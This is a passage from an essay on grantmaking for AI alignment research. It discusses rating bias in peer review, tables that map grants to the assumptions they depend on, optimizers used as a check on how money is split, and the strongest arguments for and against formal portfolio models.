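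Extra criteria may add little information. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, reviewers who saw a weakness in a proposal's method or investigator also seemed to give lower ratings for significance, innovation and environment, even though those descriptions had not changed. This resembles the halo effect at the Royal Bank of Canada. Having different people rate different criteria would probably help here too.

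### Charts of the whole field

Alignment funders have no equivalent of NPV for the reward axis of a standard bubble chart, so a table of grants and assumptions would be more useful. It would have a row for each grant, a column for each assumption the grants rely on, and a bottom row showing how much money depends on each assumption. If the table showed that $70 million of a $100 million portfolio depends on people being able to judge AI systems' answers, managers could decide whether they are comfortable with that.

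Funders could combine their tables to cover the whole field. This would take some staff time, but much less than estimating a correlation for every pair of grants. No published trial shows that such a table improves decisions, and Armstrong and Brodie's experiment suggests that a simple display can distract people from what matters. Managers should use the table to raise questions about the mix of grants, not to reject a good grant because its column is already full.

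### Using an optimizer as a check

An optimizer may be useful even if nobody follows its recommendation. A funder could run it once or twice a year, varying the weights, the shape of returns and the shared causes of failure. As with a firm's repeated runs, the areas that get money almost every time are the safest choices.

In the two-area example, this check would immediately show that the result depends on the assumption of proportional returns. BMW's engineers similarly used their model to clarify choices rather than to make them. The check works better for broad research areas than for individual grants, because a funder that decides on proposals as they arrive has no complete list to enter into the program.

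### The strongest arguments on each side

The best argument for formal models is that grantmakers can't see some problems when they review proposals one at a time, such as causes of failure that projects share, other funders' spending, and falling returns as an area grows. To build a model, people have to state their assumptions about all three, and colleagues can then dispute a particular number. Grant budgets are also large enough to justify some analysis. For a funder that gives $1 billion a year, a 1 percent improvement in results is worth as much as another $10 million in grants.

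A large funder could manage the time needed to estimate its grants' effects. If three people each spent two hours per grant on 200 grants, the work would take 1,200 hours, or about 1 percent of the annual working time of 70 staff. The same work would take all the time of 40 part-time recommenders with 30 hours each.

The strongest argument against formal models is that their inputs are mostly opinions, on which reviewers often disagree and which later results may never correct. A tiny difference between two guesses can lead an optimizer to drop a whole research area. An optimizer also selects only from existing proposals, and spending a few hundred hours finding founders for new organizations may do more good than ranking those proposals better.

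These objections are much stronger against letting a program pick individual grants than against using one to check the broad division of money, where rough inputs can be enough. For example, the technique with the 40 percent failure rate was the better addition under a wide range of assumptions, and a funder could find that out in an afternoon.
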